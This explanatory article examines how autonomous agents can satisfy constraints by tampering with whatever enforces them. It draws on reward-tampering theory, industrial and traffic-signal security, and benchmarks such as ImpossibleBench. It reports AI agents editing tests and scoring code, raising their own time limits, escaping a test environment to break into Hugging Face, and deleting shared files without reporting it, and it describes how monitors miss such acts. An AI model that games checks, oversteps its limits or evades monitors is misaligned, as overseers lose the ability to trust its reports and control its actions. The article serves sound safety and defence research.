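# Preventing autonomous agents from tampering with the infrastructure that constrains them

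## How an agent can satisfy a rule by changing what enforces it

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Examples include automated vehicles and AI programs that write software or operate a computer for someone. The people who deploy agents also give them constraints, which are limits the agent should obey while pursuing the goal, such as a red light, a maximum pressure in a vessel, or a test that new code must pass. Each constraint has an enforcement device, which is the equipment or software that sets the limit, measures whether the agent keeps to it, or imposes it. The signal at a junction is an enforcement device, as are the sensor and valve that protect a pressure vessel.

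An agent can meet a constraint by changing its own behaviour or by tampering, which means changing the enforcement device, or the information that reaches the device, so that the limit no longer restricts the agent. An agent that breaks a constraint, by contrast, exceeds a limit that is still in force. AI research on agents that interfere with their own reward is relevant to preventing tampering, as is the older engineering of computers and industrial plants, whose designers have long had to keep people from altering protective equipment.

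Waymo's driverless cars broke constraints, in this sense, in November 2026. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" and citing similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets too. The company had now halted freeway rides in California twice in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

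The closure remained in force throughout, so the department could see the violations, count them and withdraw its permission. If a vehicle instead turned its own red light green before driving through, every camera at the junction would record a crossing on green, and a regulator counting violations would find none.

### The problem stated formally

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. To add limits, researchers commonly use a constrained Markov decision process, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines as the usual ingredients (states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function) plus one or more cost functions, each with a bound on the cost the agent may run up. With a single cost the problem is:

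$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action $a_t$ in a state $s_t$. R is the reward, C the cost, d the bound, and γ a discount that makes later events count for less.

A real device cannot access the state $s_t$ directly. It produces a reading, $o_t = O(s_t;\theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ represents the device's calibration, wiring and software, so the cost is computed as $C(o_t,a_t)$. If the agent's actions don't affect $\theta_t$ and the readings are accurate, a policy that keeps the measured cost within the bound also keeps the true cost within it. If some action can change $\theta_t$, the compliant policies also include those that meet the bound by lowering the measured cost without changing the true cost. The formula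 does not distinguish these policies from honest ones. If any of them earns more reward than the best honest policy, the optimal policy is one that tampers with the device.

Related research deals with readings disturbed by noise or an outside adversary. *TCRL* (2026) limits the worst cost that could arise from any disturbance up to a fixed size, rather than the expected cost. That helps when the designer can say in advance how large the disturbance may be, but an agent that can rewrite the reading isn't held to that size.

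### A delivery vehicle at a red light

Suppose a delivery vehicle loses one point of reward for each second of delay (all the numbers here are invented). At a red light, it can wait, which takes 40 seconds; have the light changed, which takes 5 seconds; or drive through on red, which causes no delay but brings a penalty of 600 points. The table gives the expected loss from each option under five arrangements.

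| Arrangement | Wait | Change the light | Cross on red | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 600 for crossing on red | 40 | 5 | 600 | Change the light |
| Same, but the vehicle cannot change the light | 40 | not available | 600 | Wait |
| Same, but a monitor catches one change in ten, at a penalty of 600 | 40 | 65 | 600 | Wait |
| Cost on collision risk; cross traffic gets a proper red | 40.6 | 5.6 | 600 | Change the light |
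| Cost on collision risk; cross traffic still has green | 40.6 | 605 | 600 | Wait |

When the only penalty is for crossing on red, waiting is never the vehicle's best option. The vehicle drives through on red if the penalty is below 5 points and changes the light if the penalty is above 5. Raising the penalty further makes no difference.

If the vehicle cannot change the light, the penalty works as its designer intended, and any penalty above 40 points makes the vehicle wait. But the lock on the light has to be very reliable, because a vehicle stuck at a red light loses nothing by trying to change it while it waits. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected loss is 40 − 35q, which is below 40 for any q above zero. Even a lock that holds 99 times in 100 leaves a small expected gain from trying, unless failed attempts also lose points.

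If a monitor notices the change with probability p and the penalty is F, measured in seconds of waiting, changing the light is equivalent to waiting 5 + pF seconds on average. Waiting at a 40-second light is then the better option when pF is more than 35. With a penalty of 600, a detection rate of about 6 per cent is enough. An expected penalty of 60 brings the total for tampering to 65, which deters it at a 40-second light but not at a 90-second one, because the gain from tampering grows with the wait while the expected penalty stays fixed. The monitor is also an enforcement device, and if the vehicle could disable it with a further 10 seconds of effort, the total would be 15 and changing the light would again be the better option.

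The last two rows penalise collisions, which the lamp is there to prevent, instead of crossing on red. The penalty is 600,000 points, and the chance of a collision is one in a thousand when the vehicle crosses moving traffic and one in a million when the other road has stopped. If tampering changes only the signal on the vehicle's side of the junction, crossing is as risky as running the red, so the vehicle waits. If tampering makes the whole junction change over in the normal way, crossing is safe, so the vehicle still changes the light. The break-even point is an added collision risk of about 1 in 17,000. The penalty ignores the delay to everyone else, and including 200 seconds lost by drivers on the other road would make waiting the better choice by a comfortable margin. A better-chosen penalty therefore removes some reasons to tamper but misses others. It also depends on an estimate of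 risk, which is another reading, like the lamp's colour.

### When an agent has a reason to tamper

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalizes the first row of the table. It proves that if an agent can take an action that locks in all its future reward at a level above anything the legitimate task offers, the policy with the highest expected return takes that action. The proof assumes that tampering is possible and yields more reward than the task, which depends on how each system is built.

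In a small experiment, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gave learning agents in a grid puzzle a reset action that let them tamper with an added reward signal. All 20 training runs solved the puzzle without the action, but only 4 of 20 did when it was available. Why the agents used reset is less clear, since late in training they chose it less often than they would have at random. Larger systems have also found ways around limits. The firsthand accounts that Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) include agents breaking constraints their developers had thought secure. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that when an agent revises its own software, one act of tampering can persist into every later version.

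*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the incentive to tamper. It represents the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph with square nodes for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, circles for everything else, and arrows from causes to effects. Influencing some part of the world can be a means to reward only if that part lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward. A designer can therefore rule out the incentive if there is no such chain, but finding one doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the graph shows what can depend on what but not how strongly.

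The delivery vehicle can affect its penalty by changing either its position or the lamp, but the designer had only position in mind. Using a signal that the vehicle cannot change prevents it from affecting the penalty through the lamp.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a score, from tampering with the information it receives. They imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. An agent that corrupts its own sensor loses information it may need, which gives it a reason not to. It doesn't have that reason when the scoring program uses a separate sensor, such as a roadside camera or a plant's pressure gauge.

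Whether an influence counts as tampering depends on what the owner intended. In the paper's terms, an agent tampers when it breaks conditions that the user assumed would hold. An ambulance can request a green light through a channel the city provides for ambulances without breaking those conditions, but a delivery van using the same channel would break them.

The paper tests its remedies in a toy world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Each kind of object has a tile that holds its reward, and stepping on the tile flips the value between −1 and +1. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. The agent gets the correct setting if it passes the user. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

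One remedy is to have the agent score every imagined future with its current reward function, so that rewriting the function gains it nothing directly. The result then depends on whether the agent considers that a new function would redirect its later actions. If it does, it protects its current function by avoiding the user, and it keeps gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though its current function will continue to guide its actions, it leaves the tiles alone, does not avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

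Another remedy is to define the intended reward as something the agent can learn about but cannot alter. In one version, the agent infers the reward from what the user tells it. In another, it works out what the reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Both let the agent plan for corrections in advance. In the first version, the designer must specify how the user's data relate to the user's wishes, and a mistake there can lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction. In either version, the agent could still press the user for information in unwelcome ways.

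The main proposal for preventing input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw sensor readings. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its lens still has reason to believe that no diamond is there. This works only if the scoring program can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and observations at least sometimes reveal the true state of the task.

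Several of these results also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A traffic light isn't private, because drivers on the other road see it and stop. A vehicle that judged the future by today's rules would still gain from changing the light, because the change clears its path. Rewarding the vehicle based on its beliefs wouldn't help either, because it would correctly believe that the light was green. Remedies designed for a score inside a computer are much less effective when the enforcement device is a working part of the street or the plant.

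Everitt and colleagues favour removing the incentive because they do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to hold indefinitely against more capable agents. This is a serious objection to relying on such protections, but only the builder of an agent can choose its objective. A city cannot set the goals of the vehicles that pass its signals, and a water company cannot vouch for every program that reaches its network, but they can design the device that enforces the rule.

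### The equipment that imposes physical limits

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run physical processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. Examples in the 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include industrial plants, building systems and transport systems. Much of this equipment once ran in isolation on specialised hardware. It now uses ordinary operating systems and network connections, which make it easier to manage remotely but less isolated from the outside world.

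The control loop is the central part of an OT system. A sensor measures a value, such as the level in a tank, and sends it to a controller. The controller compares it with a target called the set point and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer whose owner can load new logic into its memory. Factories use PLCs because they can be reprogrammed this way, but anyone who can load new logic can also change the machine's operating limits.

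SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is software that operators use to monitor and command many controllers remotely. A control server collects readings from pumping stations or substations, displays them in a control room and sends back new set points. Operators of a large pipeline may know its condition mainly through those screens.

NIST's list of possible operational technology (OT) incidents includes tampering with each part of an enforcement device. Someone can change the limit by altering an alarm threshold, or change the measurement by sending operators inaccurate information, sometimes to hide another change. They can also interfere with the safety systems that would otherwise respond.

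Those safety systems rely on a fail-safe state, which a system enters when it detects a fault. A chemical plant may shut down. A traffic junction switches to flashing red lights when a separate unit called a conflict monitor detects a forbidden combination of lights. A fail-safe state limits the harm but does not repair the cause, and it can halt useful work, since a plant produces nothing while shut down.

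### Access control, monitoring and the reference monitor

Access control is any physical, network or software measure that decides who can change or command a device, such as a locked cabinet, a password, or a network with no route to the controller. NIST recommends that PLCs and safety systems with a key switch stay in the "Run" position except while an engineer is programming them. Monitoring is any measure that observes a device or process and raises an alarm or triggers a response after a change. In the delivery example, access control removed one of the vehicle's options, while monitoring left the option available but attached a penalty to it. Monitoring can also limit damage without deterring anyone, if the response comes before the harm.

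The most useful standard for judging access control comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the work of an expert panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences protected the machine from outsiders, but the panel worried about a malicious user who was allowed to log in and write programs, and who might use that access to alter the software that enforced the rules. An AI agent with a legitimate account on a company's systems is in much the same position, whatever its motives.

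The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what it may do. The list can take the form of a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells. A traffic signal could have a row for ambulances that permits a request for green and a row for delivery vans that permits nothing. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism:

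- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it, with no route around it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If some program is exempt from the checks, Anderson added, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The report applied this standard to a Honeywell computer of the time. The computer's hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended when it acted on a user's behalf. The operating system therefore counted as part of the checking mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. Several teams had already broken into it. Anderson put limited weight on such exercises because, although a successful break-in reveals a flaw, a failed one does not show whether the system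 is secure.

The limits of a reference monitor matter more for a pump or a traffic signal than for a computer in a guarded room. The concept assumes that the system can identify who is making each request, that the hardware works, and that other measures protect the equipment and its communication lines. A controller in a roadside cabinet therefore depends on the cabinet's lock as much as on its software. A reference monitor also checks whether a request is authorised, not whether it is safe, so a permitted user can still send a dangerous set point. Someone who covers a sensor or warms it with a lamp makes no request for the monitor to check, and only a separate check on the process can reveal the false reading.

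## AI agents that edited the tests and limits they were given

The delivery vehicle is invented, but AI systems have done the equivalent in software. Researchers at Sakana AI, Oxford and the University of British Columbia built The AI Scientist to carry out machine-learning research from first idea to finished paper. They gave its experiments a two-hour limit. They told Dharna and colleagues that when some experiments hit the limit, the system tried to raise it to four hours instead of speeding up its code. Google DeepMind's FunSearch evolves programs to solve mathematical problems. Its developers scored the programs by comparing their output with a stored correct answer, and FunSearch altered that answer to make it easier to match.

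### Limits that exist only in the designer's mind

Designers often leave limits unwritten because they expect a system to approach a task roughly as a person would. Human players follow these limits out of common sense, but Dharna and colleagues argue that an AI agent is "bound only by what is actually implemented".

In one experiment, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls and ramps. The playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for going outside them. The hiders then learned to push the ramps, which the seekers needed, out through the boundary.

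In another account, agents learning to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II earned more and more reward, and the researchers took this for progress. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where they controlled their units. Outside that area, the game's built-in AI took over and fought rather well. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. They could instead have penalized the agents each time it did.

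In a third case, this time in real hardware, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady wave. They scored each candidate on samples lasting two milliseconds. One circuit earned a near-perfect score without producing a steady wave. It worked as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to look stable during the samples.

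These three systems used gaps between what their designers had built and what they had meant, without editing any rules. The AI Scientist instead tried to change a time limit that its designers had written down. But there was a similar gap in that case, because the developers meant to set a limit and put it in a file the system could edit, which in effect made it a default setting. Accounts like these can't show how common the behaviour is, because people collect them for being surprising.

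### Coding tasks that only a cheat can pass

To count cheating reliably, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks that no honest agent could pass. They took 103 self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench, two established collections in which automated tests decide whether an agent's code is correct. A language model then altered the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, it changed one expected answer, so that, for example, a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so that the function had to return both. For the repairs, the researchers threw out any altered test that the known correct solution could still pass.

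The agents' instructions were to leave the tests alone and to stop if a test contradicted the description. An honest agent therefore scores zero.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off repairs and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting repairs, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent. The models cheated much less on the puzzles, and GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models cheated more often on the altered versions of easy repairs than on those of hard ones.

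Only some of this cheating was tampering, in which agents edited the tests. Other agents left the tests unchanged and wrote code that returned the expected answers, for instance by detecting which test was running. On the conflicting repairs, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their cheating runs, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. If the 79 per cent share applied to Opus 4.1's main results, that model edited the tests in about two-fifths of its attempts at those repairs.

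A programmer might object that tests are often more up to date than the description beside them, so an agent that follows the tests may be making a fair guess at what its user wants. In one run that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty test and correctly explained in a comment why the test could not be right. This weakens the case for calling the agent dishonest, but it does little to reassure the owner of an enforcement device, because the agent relied on its own judgement to override clear instructions not to touch the test. An agent could reason the same way about a pressure sensor it believes is faulty, and it might be wrong.

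Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the puzzles. In the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated on up to 92 per cent of puzzles with looser wording and 1 per cent with the strictest. o3's rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Even the loosest wording told the agents, in capitals, not to modify the tests. On the more realistic repairs, stricter wording had less effect, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 per cent.

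### Locking the tests and watching the agent

Zhong and colleagues also tried access control on the same tasks. When they hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and prevented edits. This worked well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing the tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code to fit a test they could still read.

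*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) showed that blocking one way of cheating can leave another open. The agents had to improve a machine-learning model, and the program that scored the model sat in the same workspace as the agents' own code. An agent could raise its score dishonestly by changing the scoring program or by letting the model train on the test data. Scripted attacks of both kinds succeeded when the workspace was unprotected. Protecting only the scoring program or only the data left the other exposed, and successful attacks fell to zero only when both were protected.

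Atinafu and Cohen then ran agents built on two small open models, without instructing them to cheat. The agents changed the scoring program in about half of the runs and never targeted the test data. The figure needs some caution because any edit to the scoring program counted as an attempt, whatever the reason. The researchers computed the official score with a clean copy of the program kept outside the workspace, so an agent's edits to its own copy didn't affect the result. Runs with this protection took 25 to 31 per cent longer.

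Agents may keep trying to get around a restriction after it stops them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that looked for other ways to take an action after their developers, Alibaba's Qwen team, had blocked it. Failed attempts had little downside for the agents.

Zhong and colleagues also tested letting agents flag a faulty task for a person and end the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, with only a small loss in performance on the solvable tasks. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option makes compliance easier, which neither access control nor monitoring does. The drop in the OpenAI models' cheating suggests that much of it came from having to keep submitting work after the tests had failed. Letting agents resubmit after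 a failure had raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent.

The researchers also used two Claude models as monitors, giving them full records of the agents' work and asking them to pick out the cheats. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the puzzles. On the repairs, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. Some of the cheats they missed came with a plausible excuse. In one, the agent said that obeying the faulty test kept the code compatible with older software, and the monitor accepted this. The monitors also flagged some runs on the original, solvable tasks. Most of those that the researchers checked by hand were real cheats, which shows that agents cheated even on tasks that they could have passed honestly.

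Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, likewise found an AI judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating. Extra tests that the agents had never seen caught little that the judge missed. Improper changes that look like ordinary work are harder to detect.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents behave when they can see that a check has caught another agent cheating. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, a third cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated, so a monitor that leaves rejected work where other agents can read it may spread the method. These agents faced no penalty when caught, unlike the delivery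 vehicle, which would easily be deterred by a monitor that caught half of all cheats.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. Routine monitoring could have caught every incident catalogued so far, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

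### Agents that rewrite their own supporting software

The agents in these experiments worked on someone else's code. A self-improving agent also rewrites its own harness, the software that runs the language model, gives it tools, scores its work and stores the results. The agent makes a change, tests the new version, keeps whichever version does better and repeats. Because the harness includes the scoring program, the agent is allowed to change how its own work is scored.

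*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* gives an example in which a long and mostly harmless revision contains two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it. The paper classifies each improper change by where it acts and by what it violates. A change can act on how the harness runs a new version, evaluates it, selects a winner, records results or passes material on to later versions. It can violate any of seven obligations:

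- measurements must support the conclusions drawn from them
- records must match what happened
- the harness must follow the set procedure
- actions must stay within what the owner permits
- protected files must stay intact
- results must carry the right source
- nothing required may be missing

To find a reliable auditor, the researchers had a language model plant pairs of edits in real revisions. Each pair had one improper edit and one harmless edit, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Claude Opus 5 judged 90.4 per cent of individual edits correctly. Finding the improper edits in a whole revision was harder, and the eight general-purpose models found between 25 and 87 per cent of them. The researchers chose a cheaper model, GPT 5.6 Luna, which found 75 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. They then ran it on the published records of five systems.

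| System | What it revises | Iterations with a finding | Findings still present in the final best agent (average) | Most common place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs | 84.6% | Not traceable | Running |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the process that improves them | 73.6% | 5.2 | Evaluating |
| DGM | A pool of coding agents | 63.1% | 3.5 | Recording |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces, not its own harness | 29.6% | 1.0 | Running |
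| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.3 | Evaluating |

These rates are less certain than they look. The classification ignores intent and benefit, so it counts a careless edit that loses track of where a result came from as well as a faked score. If each ordinary edit had a 6.3 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, a revision with ten harmless edits would have an almost even chance of raising at least one. The true effect is probably smaller, because the harmless edits in the test were written to resemble improper ones. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted cases.

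In HyperAgents and DGM, some improper changes from the first ten iterations were still there after 80 to 100, which is more troubling than the exact rates. The selection step kept versions that scored well and included no separate check on whether a high score was genuine.

### How often current models cheat

The models in Zhong and colleagues' study are well over a year old. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a more recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its cheating test runs 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which each model cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked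 to free space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent of runs, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9 and 62.8 per cent.

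Some of the strongest models cheat least, which shows that cheating is not an unavoidable result of capability. The two studies' figures of 76 per cent and 0.8 per cent do not show a decline in cheating, because Gray Swan's tasks have honest solutions and the impossible repairs had none. Other tests from 2026 gave much higher figures. MIRI cites an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. The institute counts any action outside the permitted scope as cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

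Reports from everyday use are plentiful but weak evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents from public posts, sorted into types by a language model. Only 45 concern tampering with tests, compared with 237 about unauthorised access. The count for tests may be low because users can report only what they notice, and a successful edit to a test is easy to overlook.

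Even the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, matters for an agent that works all day, because the agent would cheat on about eight of every thousand such tasks it completes.

### From test files to signals and plants

Applying these findings to a traffic signal or a pump requires inference. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that the problems will be larger where the stakes are higher. Some support comes from Anthropic research from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none. But these were still computer tasks, and a change of wording had moved GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent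 on the same puzzles. A rate measured on programming tests is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would cheat at a water plant, and could be too high or too low.

The rates carry over less well than the underlying conditions, which are pressure to reach a target and limits that someone can rewrite. In the radio circuit case, a search process had already exploited the physical world around it. Dharna and colleagues also describe a model that learned to operate a claw while a person judged its work through a camera. The model placed the claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be handling the object when it wasn't. It tampered with the input to the check without needing access to any software.

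One case close to heavy industry comes from a fusion reactor in Switzerland, where researchers trained an AI controller to hold the hot plasma steady with magnetic coils. It succeeded for two seconds, which the plasma physicists had thought impossible, but it relied partly on coils intended for another purpose, and this put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the researchers not to use that strategy again because it might break the reactor. The researchers solved the problem with access control, removing the controller's access to those coils and retraining it successfully. This was not tampering, because nobody had given the controller a limit on strain, but the controller did use real equipment in a way that an engineer would have ruled out.

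None of these cases involves an AI agent that altered a traffic signal or a plant's protective equipment to satisfy a constraint it was given. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because most of the cases come from programming tests and machine-learning laboratories, where such equipment is rare.

An agent at a plant would face several obstacles to tampering that a coding agent does not. A test file is often in the folder where the coding agent is already working, whereas a signal controller may be on another network, inside a locked cabinet. Some protective devices are wired so that no message can change them. A coding agent can also see the result of an attempt at once and try again, up to ten times in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. At a plant, feedback is slower, and a clumsy attempt may trigger a shutdown that everyone notices.

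The law is a less direct obstacle. Interfering with a traffic signal or a water supply can lead to criminal charges, but editing a test file normally does not. Prosecutors would charge people and companies, so the charges restrain an agent only if they lead its developer to train it differently or its operator to limit its access.

Developers train models to refuse to break into other people's systems, which should make tampering with outside infrastructure less likely than editing a test, but this training has not always been enough. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to a cybersecurity test. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI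 models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. The July agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so breaking in was closer to their assigned work than it would be for a delivery vehicle, but Hugging Face's systems were still outside their test environment.

Distance and training against intrusion both protect equipment that the agent has no permission to use. Neither helps if a utility gives an agent an account on the system that sets its pumps' limits. The agent can then change a limit as easily as it can edit a test file, unless the device itself blocks the change.

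## Traffic signals with a hard-wired conflict monitor

The conflict monitor is the part of a traffic signal that blocks certain changes no matter who requests them. It watches the lamps independently of the computer that runs them. In many cabinets its rules are wires soldered to a circuit board, so no one can change them over the network. Two groups of American researchers have tested how well this protects a junction. One found that the monitor stopped the most dangerous light patterns but still allowed plenty of other tampering. The other defeated the monitor in the laboratory.

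### Inside the cabinet

The equipment that runs a junction is in a metal cabinet at the roadside. Detectors register approaching vehicles, most commonly using video cameras or induction loops. An induction loop is a coil under the road whose electrical behaviour changes when a car's metal body is above it. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2003 survey in which these two types made up 79 per cent of American detection systems.

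The detectors send signals to the controller, a rugged computer that selects which lights to show. At the simplest junctions, it follows a stored timing plan regardless of traffic. At others, the main road keeps its green until a detector registers a vehicle on the side road, or the timing depends on detectors on both roads. The controller operates the lamps through relays, which are electrically controlled switches that turn the current to each lamp on and off.

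A cable or radio network link connects the controller to a traffic centre, where engineers can load new timing plans, watch video from the junction and respond to congestion remotely. Signals originally had no such link, so anyone who wanted to change one had to open the cabinet. In the same 2003 survey, 62 per cent of American signals worked as part of an interconnected system.

The conflict monitor sits between the controller and the lamps. It compares the lights actually showing with a list of permitted combinations. If a forbidden combination appears, or a yellow or red light is too short, the monitor overrides the controller and makes the junction's lights flash. They keep flashing until a technician comes to the cabinet and resets the monitor by hand.

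### The rule table

A monitor with 16 channels can watch 16 separate signals, such as the light for northbound traffic or a left-turn arrow. Each channel forms a pair with each of the 15 others. Multiplying 16 by 15 counts every pair twice, so the number of different pairs is

$$\frac{16 \times 15}{2} = 120$$

*Understanding the Security of Traffic Signal Infrastructure*, by Ning, Zhang and Remias, describes a programming card with 120 pairs of small holes, one for each pair of channels. To allow two signals to show green together, an engineer solders a wire between the matching holes. Without a wire, the monitor treats the two signals as conflicting.

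A crossroads with four streams of through traffic and no turning arrows has 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, and its card needs two wires.

| Pair of signals | Wire on the card | If both show green |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound and southbound | Yes | Permitted |
| Eastbound and westbound | Yes | Permitted |
| Northbound and eastbound | No | Junction flashes |
| Northbound and westbound | No | Junction flashes |
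| Southbound and eastbound | No | Junction flashes |
| Southbound and westbound | No | Junction flashes |

Each of the four signals can be green or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The monitor allows a combination only if every pair of greens in it has a wire. Seven combinations are allowed: no greens, a single green in any of the four directions, north with south, and east with west. If all four signals are green, there are four forbidden pairs, any one of which would make the junction flash.

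Most mistakes in the card's wiring are on the safe side. If a wire breaks, the monitor rejects a harmless combination of signals and sets the junction flashing, which somebody will notice. A card with no wires would still let one signal at a time turn green. The monitor allows more combinations only if someone adds a wire, which takes a soldering iron and an open cabinet.

The conflict monitor comes close to the reference monitor that Anderson described in 1972. Nobody can change its rules over the network, it checks the lamps themselves whatever software the controller is running, and an engineer can compare its 120 entries with a plan of the junction in a few minutes. Its task is easier in one respect, because it applies the same rules to a city engineer's mistake and an intruder's command, while Anderson's mechanism had to identify who was making each request.

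### What the Michigan researchers could change

Ghena and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, carried out what they called the first publicly available security evaluation of a working traffic signal system. A road agency in the state, which asked to remain anonymous, gave them access to its network and equipment. It ran just under 100 signals over a very large area, mostly in towns, and linked them by radio because cables would have cost too much. They found three classes of weakness:

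- The radio network had no encryption, so outsiders could get onto it.
- Devices on the network still had the usernames and passwords that their manufacturers had set.
- The controllers ran outdated software with a publicly known flaw.

The agency and the manufacturers were each responsible for some of these problems. The controller could give users different levels of access, but the manufacturer had left that feature off by default and the agency had never turned it on. On some equipment, the owner could not change the factory password without losing a function. The controller's manufacturer had already fixed the software flaw but left the fix out of its update notes, and the researchers learned of it only by asking.

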